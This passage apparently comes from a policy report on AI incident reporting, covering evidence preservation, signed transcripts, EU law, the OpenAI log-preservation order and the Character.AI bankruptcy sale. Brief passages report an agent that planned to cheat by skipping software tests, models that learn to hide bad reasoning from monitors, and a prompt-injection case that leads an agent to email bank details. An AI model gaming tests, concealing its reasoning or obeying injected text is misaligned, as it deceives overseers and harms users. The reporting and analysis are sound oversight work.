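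The study can't show how common any of these harms are among children who use AI. Journalists tend to report sudden, shocking events, so a child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot probably won't appear. None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. Jiao and colleagues also didn't record which company made each product or how each incident came to light, so their data can't show whether one chatbot harms children more than another, or whether parents, schools or journalists are best at noticing harm. A pooled system could collect both facts by asking each person who reports which product was involved and how they knew about the harm.

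## Who should keep the conversation behind a report

Pooled reports can show that many people have the same complaint about a chatbot. Finding out why means examining individual cases, and there is little to examine without the conversation. The FTC has the Utah mother's description of what ChatGPT was telling her son. An investigator can't tell from her description whether ChatGPT urged him to stop his medication or went along with a decision he had already made, and the two faults might need different fixes. The conversation would show which happened, but the fullest copy, if it still exists, is with OpenAI, the company she was complaining about.

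Supporters of preserving reports want a copy of the conversation kept outside the developer's control. Privacy advocates worry about every extra copy, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell their families.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what evidence would explain an AI agent's failure. An AI agent is a system that can browse websites, run code or make purchases for its user. The paper traces incidents to three kinds of cause. *System factors* are the developer's choices, such as training data and standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the task and its surroundings. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's own mistakes in understanding or acting.

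Suppose an agent reads a web page containing malicious text and then emails the user's bank details to a stranger. The user sees only the email. The cause might be a poor filter on incoming text or an email tool with more access than it needed. To find out, an investigator would want the agent's activity log, documentation of the system (and ideally access to it), and information about its tools. Public incident databases usually lack this material because contributions are voluntary and the details are sensitive. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

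Much of this also applies to ordinary chatbots:

| Evidence | Why it matters | Who can save it |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Shows what led to the answer, and whether the user asked for it | User and developer |
| Date and time | Connects the answer to a particular update | User and developer |
| Access route and location | Another company's app may add its own instructions, and laws differ between places | User and developer |
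| Model and exact version | One product name can cover several models | Developer; the user may see only a name |
| Settings | A longer reasoning mode, for example, can change the answer | Developer, and a user who notices them |
| Memory of earlier chats | Can influence a new conversation | Developer; the user may see only part of it |
| Hidden instructions | Can cause behavior that the user did nothing to prompt | Developer or app maker |
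| Agent's written reasoning and action log | Shows what the agent did and may show why | Mostly the developer or app maker |

Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms miss some of these details, and even a careful user can't supply the hidden instructions, which can matter more than anything the user typed. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues cite the company's explanation that a change to the system prompt had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users who saved the strange answers still couldn't see that instruction.

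An agent's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, can also reveal a cause that its final answer conceals. In one test that Ezell and colleagues describe, an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping software tests. But the same research found that penalizing such thoughts during training can teach a model to hide its bad behavior, so innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove that the model behaved well.

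Some of the evidence is about the company. Sidhu and colleagues propose preserving records of safeguards, approvals and changes made after release, which can show whether somebody knew of a risk and accepted it. For instance, a user's transcript could not have shown that some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update.

### Why running the conversation again may fail

An investigator without the original record may not be able to reproduce a dangerous answer by sending the chatbot the same messages, because its answers vary by chance. If a dangerous answer appears once in 50 tries, ten reruns have an 82% chance of missing it (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), and the investigator would need about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

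That calculation assumes the company hasn't since replaced the model, rewritten the hidden instructions or added a filter. The investigator's own account also lacks the user's saved memory and weeks of earlier chats. Timing can matter too. One Claude Code bug appeared only after an idle hour, so somebody who pasted in the same messages one after another would never have triggered it.

A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that a complaint is false. A successful one shows that the chatbot can behave badly but can't prove what the chatbot told a particular person.

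### Forged transcripts

Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot in about a minute. A user can also tell a chatbot to repeat a sentence, then crop the request out of the screenshot. An exported conversation is little better if the user can edit the file. Easy forgery also hurts honest users, because a company can suggest that a genuine screenshot is fake and they have no good way to show otherwise.

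A *signed export* would help people detect altered conversations. When a user downloaded a conversation, the developer's server would use a secret key to attach a digital signature. Anyone could check the signature with the matching public key, and the check would fail if anyone had changed even one word. The signature would have to cover the whole conversation, including its timestamps and the model version, or users could still leave out unfavorable parts.

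A *hash* is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. It is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. A user could deposit the hash of a transcript with an outside body and prove years later that the transcript had not changed since. The body would never see the conversation. But a hash can't show that the transcript was genuine on the day of the deposit, so it works best with a signature.

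Both techniques are old and require few resources, but they are only a design option for preserving reported conversations. No major consumer chatbot appears to offer signed transcripts to people who want to complain.

### Four places to keep the record

| Who keeps it | Strength | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Needs nobody's permission | Effort, often in the middle of a crisis | The copy is incomplete, lost or open to doubt |
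| The developer, which must freeze the record when someone reports | Can include everything, without moving private data | Storing old versions and suspending deletion | The accused company loses, alters or narrows the record |
| A regulator | Can have power to demand missing parts and punish destruction | Secure storage and trained staff | Officials use the data for something else, or people stop reporting |
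| An independent body | Neither the accused company nor the government | Lasting funding and strong security | It closes, suffers a break-in or can't get the developer's records |

Users should save what they can, but the people who most need evidence are badly placed to collect it. The bereaved parent who complained to the FTC, for example, had kept only screenshots.

A duty to freeze would cover the transcript, memory, settings, hidden instructions and version, and the developer would have to keep a working copy of the model for some time. US law already imposes a narrow duty of this kind on online services that report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which must preserve what they reported for a year. For other harms, the report would have to arrive before the conversation was deleted. The record may also be split between two companies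 if one has built its app on the other's model. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the company running a system can't always monitor the material users give it.

A regulator's copy would survive the developer's bankruptcy, but the regulator might share it. Any US law enforcement agency can get access to the FTC's complaint database, so somebody who had told a chatbot about using illegal drugs would be unwise to file the transcript there. A regulator might also have to release transcripts in response to freedom-of-information requests. The FTC could black out names in a one-paragraph complaint before giving it to Gizmodo, but doing the same for 300 pages of conversation would be much harder.

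NASA's handling of pilots' reports suggests people will trust an independent recipient, but NASA is publicly funded and removes identifying details. A small nonprofit holding thousands of transcripts would attract hackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI stores nothing by default.

These arrangements can be combined. The developer could freeze the full record and immediately send its hash to an independent body, which would also keep the person's report and, with permission, the transcript. The hash would make any later change to the frozen record detectable, and most of the private material would stay with the developer. The developer could still delete the record or freeze an incomplete one, so a regulator would need the power to punish either. This combination looks better than any of the four arrangements alone, although nobody appears to have tried it for chatbots.

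### What European law already provides

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organizations using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties, and they won't cover an ordinary chatbot. Six months is also short, given that the first state lawsuit against OpenAI came more than a year after the Utah mother's complaint.

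Companies that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. This requirement helps only once the company has recognized an incident. Article 73's rule against altering a system before telling the authorities has the same limit.

Privacy law gives users more rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the man in the Irish example can demand a copy of his personal data, normally free and within a month. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that a patient could use this right to prepare a lawsuit against a dentist. Under Article 18, which is less well known, he can also make a company keep data it no longer needs if he needs them for a legal claim. This is the closest thing European chatbot users have to a power to stop a company from deleting their conversations.

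The right covers his messages and what the chatbot has stored about him, but the company could argue that its hidden instructions and internal tests are not data about him. His sister can't use the right without his authority. If he had died, the GDPR would no longer protect his data, though some countries have their own rules for the data of people who have died.

An injured person could use the EU's new Product Liability Directive to obtain the company's internal records. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognized psychological harm. If the person shows a court that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective, which the company can try to rebut.

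This gives the company a strong incentive to hand over evidence, but only after somebody sues. The company might argue that its chatbot was on the market before the cutoff, or that bad advice is information and therefore not a product under the directive. The disclosure duty also covers only evidence the company still has. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability law that would have let courts order companies to preserve evidence about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

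### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The largest attempt to preserve chatbot conversations came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and want to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduces their articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all the logs. She asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

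By May OpenAI had still not said it would preserve those chats. Wang's *Order* (2025) then required it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users might delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Presumably many other people had deleted chats about an illness or a marriage, and OpenAI had to keep those too.

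The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the blanket duty as of 26 September 2025, after about four months. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. This is useful for harm reports because it shows that OpenAI can find particular accounts and preserve their conversations without keeping everyone else's.

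The publishers then fought over access to the logs, and in January 2026 Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes three safeguards that had satisfied Wang: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order limited how the publishers could use the material. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on a way to protect users' privacy.

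In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that deletions continued after the May order. They also say that OpenAI removed so much from the 20 million logs that they became "unusable". OpenAI had not commented when the Associated Press reported the request in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

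If the allegations are true, even a federal court order can't guarantee that an accused company will keep the evidence. The complaint about redaction points to a harder problem, because someone investigating an injury has to connect the conversation to the person who was hurt. Removing identities could make the record useless for that purpose, even though publishers looking for copied articles don't need to know who the users were.

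### The privacy case

People confide in chatbots partly because they think the conversation is private, and some chatbots encourage that belief. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI "therapist" that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

A transcript often contains other people's secrets too. The Utah son's conversations apparently included claims that his parents were dangerous, and a different user might describe a friend's abortion or a colleague's drinking. None of these people agreed to appear in an incident file. The person who reports a conversation also isn't always the person who had it. The Irish man's sister sent his chats to the company, and he might have preferred that she didn't. A reporting body could accept a relative's account immediately but ask the user before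 storing the transcript, unless the user has died or is too ill to decide.

Removing names only partly protects users' privacy. A conversation that mentions a small town, a rare illness and a recent divorce may still identify the user to anyone who knows them. Sidhu and colleagues point to research on de-anonymization attacks, which recover identities from data that companies have tried to protect.

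Some material is dangerous even to store. Child safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that a reporting system could accidentally distribute child sexual abuse images, so an archive of transcripts would have to exclude them, as FLARE-AI does.

A company that keeps conversations may try to sell them if it goes bankrupt, as Character.AI did. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It then put its platform up for auction. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the auction included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats cover self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and come with internet addresses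 and the risk scores that Character.AI gave users it had flagged.

Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard contract the company filed the next month. A company formed one day before Character.AI selected it made the opening bid of $10 million. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the proposed agreement neither required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections nor limited its use of the data. By then, 42 attorneys general opposed the terms.

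The same bidder won with an offer of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will run the platform, that chats will move with it so users can keep their accounts, and that no data from under-18 users' accounts will transfer. According to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026), the court has appointed an independent privacy ombudsman. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, so the transfer is still only planned.

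Excluding minors answers the worst objection, but perhaps not completely. A 19-year-old's account may still contain chats from when she was 15, and the states had asked for protection of chats people wrote as minors.

Calli Schroeder of the privacy group EPIC, quoted in its *AI Weekly*, called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". But *The New Distressed Asset*, a guide to AI bankruptcies by the law firm Spencer Fane, warns that a court-approved sale may not override European or Californian privacy duties. Users would still have to enforce those duties against a new owner they did not choose.

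The sale also puts evidence at risk. The attorneys general believe that Character.AI's service broke consumer protection laws, and the minors' chats could help prove it. Those chats will stay behind when the platform moves, and the company did not specify in its announcement what will happen to them. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but could also destroy the best record of what happened to the children. A court could prevent that loss by giving a sealed copy of the relevant chats to an independent custodian and barring any commercial use.

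### Evidence that would settle the choice

Researchers could fairly easily collect the facts needed to choose between these arrangements. They could start by asking people who have complained whether they still have the conversation, and asking the developer the same question after one month, six months and a year. If most records disappear within weeks, a duty to freeze them is urgent. If users usually have good copies, an upload button might be enough in many cases.

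Another study could measure how much the material hidden from users helps investigators. One team would investigate past failures with known causes using only users' transcripts, and another would investigate the same failures using the full technical record. If both teams found the right cause about equally often, there would be little reason to store the more sensitive data.

A reporting service could also randomly vary whether it tells people their transcript will go to the developer, a regulator or an independent body, and count how many in each group agree to attach it. This would be useful because even a well-designed arrangement fails if people are too frightened to use it.

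The most important thing to test is whether developers can be trusted to preserve reported conversations unchanged. Researchers could open test accounts, as CCDH did, save every conversation, report some of them, and request the developer's preserved copies months later. If those copies matched the researchers' own, with the right model version and nothing missing, the case for moving intimate conversations to another organization would be much weaker.

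## Whether anyone must read, answer and publish reports

A preserved conversation is of little use if nobody reads it. Supporters of outside channels agree that people should be able to report harm to someone other than the developer. They disagree about whether the recipient should then have to do anything. At present the duties vary widely:

| Channel | Who may file | Must anyone review it? | Does the person reporting get an answer? | Are results public? | Can the recipient compel evidence or a remedy? |
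|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious-incident reports | Mainly providers | Yes under Article 73; Article 55 sets no such duty | No duty to tell the injured person | No duty to publish | Yes |
| EU AI Act complaint | Anyone who suspects a breach | Authority must consider it but need not investigate | Not guaranteed | No duty to publish | Yes, but only the Commission for general-purpose models |
| EU Digital Services Act complaint | Users of the service | Yes | Yes, on its status | Yearly totals | Yes |
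| California and New York portals | Developers and the public (in New York, from January 2027) | Only developers' reports | Not guaranteed | Yearly summaries | Attorneys general can seek fines |
| FTC complaint | Anyone | No | Confirmation and suggested next steps | Totals; single complaints through records requests | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Editors choose | Not guaranteed | Yes | No |
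| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Depends on the recipient | Depends on the recipient | Depends on the recipient | No |
| VAERS (vaccines) | Anyone | Analysts look for patterns | No individual verdict | Yes, without names | Yes, through the FDA |
| CFPB (banks and lenders) | Consumers | Bureau forwards most complaints | Usually, from the company | Yes, without personal details | Yes |

A complaint under the Digital Services Act gives a chatbot user the most rights, but it must allege a breach of the law. The bank complaints system is the best precedent for getting people an answer, because the bureau leaves companies to answer most complaints.

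Dai and colleagues propose that whoever runs a reporting scheme decide in advance which patterns call for a response. In their ChatGPT example, reports of dangerous flattery would lead to the return of an earlier model and a review of why internal tests had missed the problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more cautious, treating reports as a starting point for regulation that need not lead to new requirements for companies. Officials would read them to learn what was going wrong but could decide not to act on a particular case.

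An agency with few staff has to choose its cases, which is the argument for letting it decide which reports to read and answer. But people who never get a response have little reason to report again. Wei and Heim write that some railroad companies left the confidential reporting scheme modeled on aviation's because they thought it ineffective. They also cite research suggesting that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make the regulators look bad. A rule that an agency "may" read public reports would let such a regulator leave them unread.

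### Secrecy against publication

People report more when they feel safe. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit. An engineer who discovered that a chatbot's self-harm filter had been off for a week would have the same worry about lawyers obtaining the report. Fear of exposure can also change which kinds of incident people report.

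Keeping reports secret also protects people who didn't file them. If someone publishes a working jailbreak before the developers have fixed it, anyone can use it. If the FTC had published the Utah son's conversations, his neighbors could have read about his illness.

These reasons justify hiding different things. The engineer needs her name kept out of the record, the son needs his transcript kept private, and the jailbreak has to stay secret until it is fixed. None of these reasons justifies hiding which chatbot was involved, how many similar reports exist or what the company did about them. The company may want that information hidden to protect its reputation, but that is a much weaker reason.

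The best evidence for openness comes from medicine. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 comparison of reporting systems by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes how outside researchers have searched the FDA's public database of suspected drug reactions for interactions between drugs. It also describes RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators that began in 1998. Its members analyzed reports and investigated individual cases, and found dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and ordinary reporting had missed. The FDA issued warnings and manufacturers' labels changed. Researchers could do similar work on chatbots only if they had access to more than yearly totals.

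A public record of complaints would also help courts and buyers. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects out of public view. A family suing over a chatbot may never hear of another family that settled a similar case. A dated record would help the family show what the company had been told. A school choosing between two chatbots has even less information. *The California Report* cites a 2024 index of openness in which major AI developers scored 15% on average for information about their products' effects after release, their lowest score in any area.

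Publication can also expose an agency that does nothing. If California's emergency office, which "may review" public reports, had to publish the number it had left unread, legislators could see whether it ever reviewed any. But exposure alone doesn't fix inaction, and *The California Report* acknowledges critics who call disclosure without consequences "transparency washing".

Several compromises are possible:

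- **Delay.** *The California Report* would let officials publish general risks immediately but give companies advance notice of specific weaknesses. This works well for a jailbreak, provided the delay has an end date. It makes less sense for a chatbot that discourages people from taking medication, because users can protect themselves only if they know.
- **Summaries.** These are cheap and protect privacy, but they can leave out nearly everything useful. "Four critical incidents" tells a school nothing. A summary that named the product, the kind of harm, the number of reports and the company's response would.
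- **Anonymized reports.** NASA publishes pilots' reports this way, but long chatbot conversations are much harder to anonymize.
- **Different access for different people.** Under the framework in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), developers would give safety-critical information to governments and to one another, and independent experts would receive the key parts. This could let a psychiatrist study real transcripts without putting them online, but somebody has to choose the experts, and it should not be the company.

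Gailmard and colleagues found that all eleven systems they compared give the public some access to their data, although several release only summaries or anonymized reports. Total secrecy would be unusual even in aviation. For chatbots, a sensible default would be to publish a summary of each report with the product's name, give vetted researchers access to the transcripts, and delay releasing only the details an attacker could use.

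### Three schemes for combining channels

Three American proposals would combine company reports and public reports in one system. The oldest, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. It proposes using voluntary, mandatory and public reporting together because each has weaknesses. Companies often don't report when reporting is voluntary, and mandatory rules miss harms that legislators did not foresee. Reports from the public and journalists can catch those harms, but their coverage is patchy.

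Dixon and Frase would also have one federal body decide which facts every report must contain, while individual agencies could ask for more. They cite healthcare as a warning, because American states adopted a common list of serious medical errors in different ways, which made the results hard to combine into national figures. They want an independent board, like the one that investigates plane crashes, to investigate the most significant AI incidents. Companies would have to design their systems to support such investigations, and Dixon and Frase suggest exploring an equivalent of the flight recorder.

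*The California Report*, which Governor Newsom requested, was published in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53. It too proposes combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, but it would start with a small, tightly defined set of harms and widen the definition as officials learned from the reports. Reports would go to agencies that already have relevant powers. These agencies could keep a company's report confidential and still share anonymized findings with its competitors.

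Gailmard and colleagues reach similar conclusions from their eleven systems and a review of 21 studies. Three of the four also worked on *The California Report*, so this isn't independent confirmation. They add more detail about incentives. A company that reported promptly and openly would be safe from punishment unless it had been willfully negligent or committed misconduct. It might also get something in return, such as data comparing its incidents with the rest of the industry's. An AI failure in a medical device would go to the FDA's existing system, and one in an aircraft to NASA's.

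The schemes differ most over how much to collect. Dixon and Frase would cover AI in every sector, and Sidhu and colleagues describe a later CSET proposal that counts near misses as incidents. The other two schemes would begin with severe harm, because many minor reports can hide the serious ones. Gailmard and colleagues cite an FDA monitoring program that started narrowly and expanded as it matured. They acknowledge that a narrow start could direct scarce staff toward speculative dangers. This has arguably happened in California, where the law covers catastrophes but leaves out most people harmed in conversations with AI.

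A narrow definition also lets companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe a study of American data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies in those states did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A very broad definition, however, can serve censorship as easily as safety. China's 2023 rules, for example, require generative AI companies to give users a way to report problems and require the companies to report "illegal content" to the government.

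The proposals also place different burdens on companies. A new investigation board and recording equipment would cost more than extending existing systems. *The California Report* suggests the lightest burden: a developer could be exempted from compulsory reporting if it tests its product thoroughly before release and publishes a summary. This is the weakest idea in the chapter, because tests can miss harmful behavior, and OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT-4o update had mostly looked good.

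The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, has published a proposal for an entirely voluntary national hub, probably at NIST. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a supporter of a federal database who would require reports of high-consequence events, including deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Utah complaint describes no death or catastrophe, so most of these schemes would treat it as a voluntary report. The three combined schemes would accept it but would not give the mother a right to an answer.

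### From the Utah complaint to a remedy

No existing law or proposal contains the whole sequence below, which combines the bank regulator's practice of forwarding complaints, Oduro's deadlines, Dai and colleagues' planned responses and the powers that American agencies already have.

1. **Filing.** The mother complains to the FTC, as she did in March 2025, under the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Besides the improvements to the form suggested earlier, it needs a question about whether anyone is in danger now. If she answers yes, she should immediately see the number of a crisis line, because no regulator can stop a breakdown that evening.

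2. **Preservation.** The FTC stores her account and, if her son agrees or is too ill to decide, the transcript. It also writes to OpenAI, asking the company to freeze its own record. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, and a letter from the FTC would make it hard to claim surprise. But nothing obliges the FTC to send one, and an ordinary complaint does not automatically stop a company from deleting a conversation.

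3. **Triage.** An FTC employee reads the complaint within a day or two and marks it urgent, because it alleges advice against prescribed medication to someone in a delusional state. The FTC can already do this but has no duty to. It would also need clinical advice, which it could seek from the FDA, whose staff assess reports of drug reactions.

4. **Notice to the developer.** The FTC forwards the complaint with a deadline. OpenAI might have two days to have a person look at the account and two weeks to explain what it found and what it changed. The bank regulator has a system for this, but the FTC does not, and OpenAI could ignore a polite request. Congress or a state would have to make the answer compulsory, as Oduro proposes for the states. The notice must also identify the son's account, so the family could not remain anonymous to the company.

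5. **Comparison with similar reports.** Investigators at the FTC or in any state search the shared complaint database for chatbots that discouraged people from taking medication. They have the access but lack consistent labels and figures on how many people use each product. Oduro would also have companies send state attorneys general standardized reports on events such as a chatbot reinforcing a delusion, with totals. If a company counted very few such events while complaints about it kept arriving, investigators would have a good reason to look inside.

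6. **Formal demand for data.** The FTC issues a civil investigative demand, or a state attorney general issues a subpoena. Either could require the frozen conversation, the model version, the hidden instructions, any tests of medication advice and a search for similar conversations. The power is already adequate. What is missing is a rule about when to use it. An agency could announce beforehand that, say, 20 credible reports of the same dangerous advice would lead either to a demand or to a published explanation of why not.

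7. **Remedy.** OpenAI could change the model voluntarily, and that would be fastest. But a company can also undo a voluntary change. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the states' concern that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's restrictions on minors. A settlement would last longer, as would a court order of the kind that eight states are already seeking against OpenAI. An order should require the company to show by testing that the fix worked. Even a good order might not compensate the son, who would probably have to sue for himself.

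8. **Public summary.** The FTC publishes the number of similar reports, the product, the alleged harm, OpenAI's answer and the outcome, and sends the mother a copy. It can publish such a summary now, within the limits on confidential business information, but it doesn't have to. Dixon and Frase's investigation board could do this job better in the most serious cases, because it would be explaining causes without also trying to win a lawsuit. No such board exists for AI.

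The first four steps could take about two weeks, without anyone having to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. They would also have given the mother much of what she wanted, which was for somebody to make the chatbot stop. The later steps could take months or years.

This suggests requiring the agency to read every report once, preserve the serious ones and forward them, while leaving it free to choose which cases to investigate. It would have to give reasons when it declined to act on a clear pattern. Forcing it to investigate would be difficult anyway, because since 1985 the US Supreme Court has presumed that courts cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law unless Congress has limited the agency's choice.

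### Cost, duplication and trivial complaints

Reading reports costs money. *The California Report* cites an estimate that running the federal system for compulsory reports of cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years. It argues that the benefits probably far exceed this cost, but the argument depends on the enormous losses from cyberattacks. Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for harm from chatbots.

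An initial reading of each report would take little staff time. The 200 ChatGPT complaints that WIRED obtained from the FTC had arrived at a rate of about six a month, which one employee could read in an afternoon. A better form would attract many more, but even 560 a week, at 20 minutes each, would occupy only about five full-time readers. Most of the expense would come from investigations, and the agency would still choose how many to open.

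Companies have a fair complaint about duplication. Wei and Heim report that 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of them overlapping. AI companies could face the same problem if every state wrote its own form. Dixon and Frase's common set of facts would help, as would letting one report satisfy several laws. For now, gaps in coverage are a larger problem than duplication. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the few existing mandates left the vast majority of AI systems in use outside any reporting framework as of May 2026.

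Duplicate reports from different people can also be useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which people report to the FAA through at least ten systems besides the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7% that others had already filed. In the Utah case, the mother, a doctor and an OpenAI employee might each know something the others did not, so an agency should link their reports and keep all three.

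Trivial complaints are the hardest of these problems, because a duty to answer makes filing more attractive. The problem can become severe, as it has at the bank regulator, which has received millions of complaints, many from businesses filing in bulk. A chatbot agency could send everyone an automatic confirmation and require individual answers only for reports of serious harm. It could also group near-identical complaints and have the developer answer them together. People would then learn to exaggerate, and some would report subscription disputes as serious harm. Staff would catch many of these reports, especially if the agency asked for a copy of the conversation with the chatbot.
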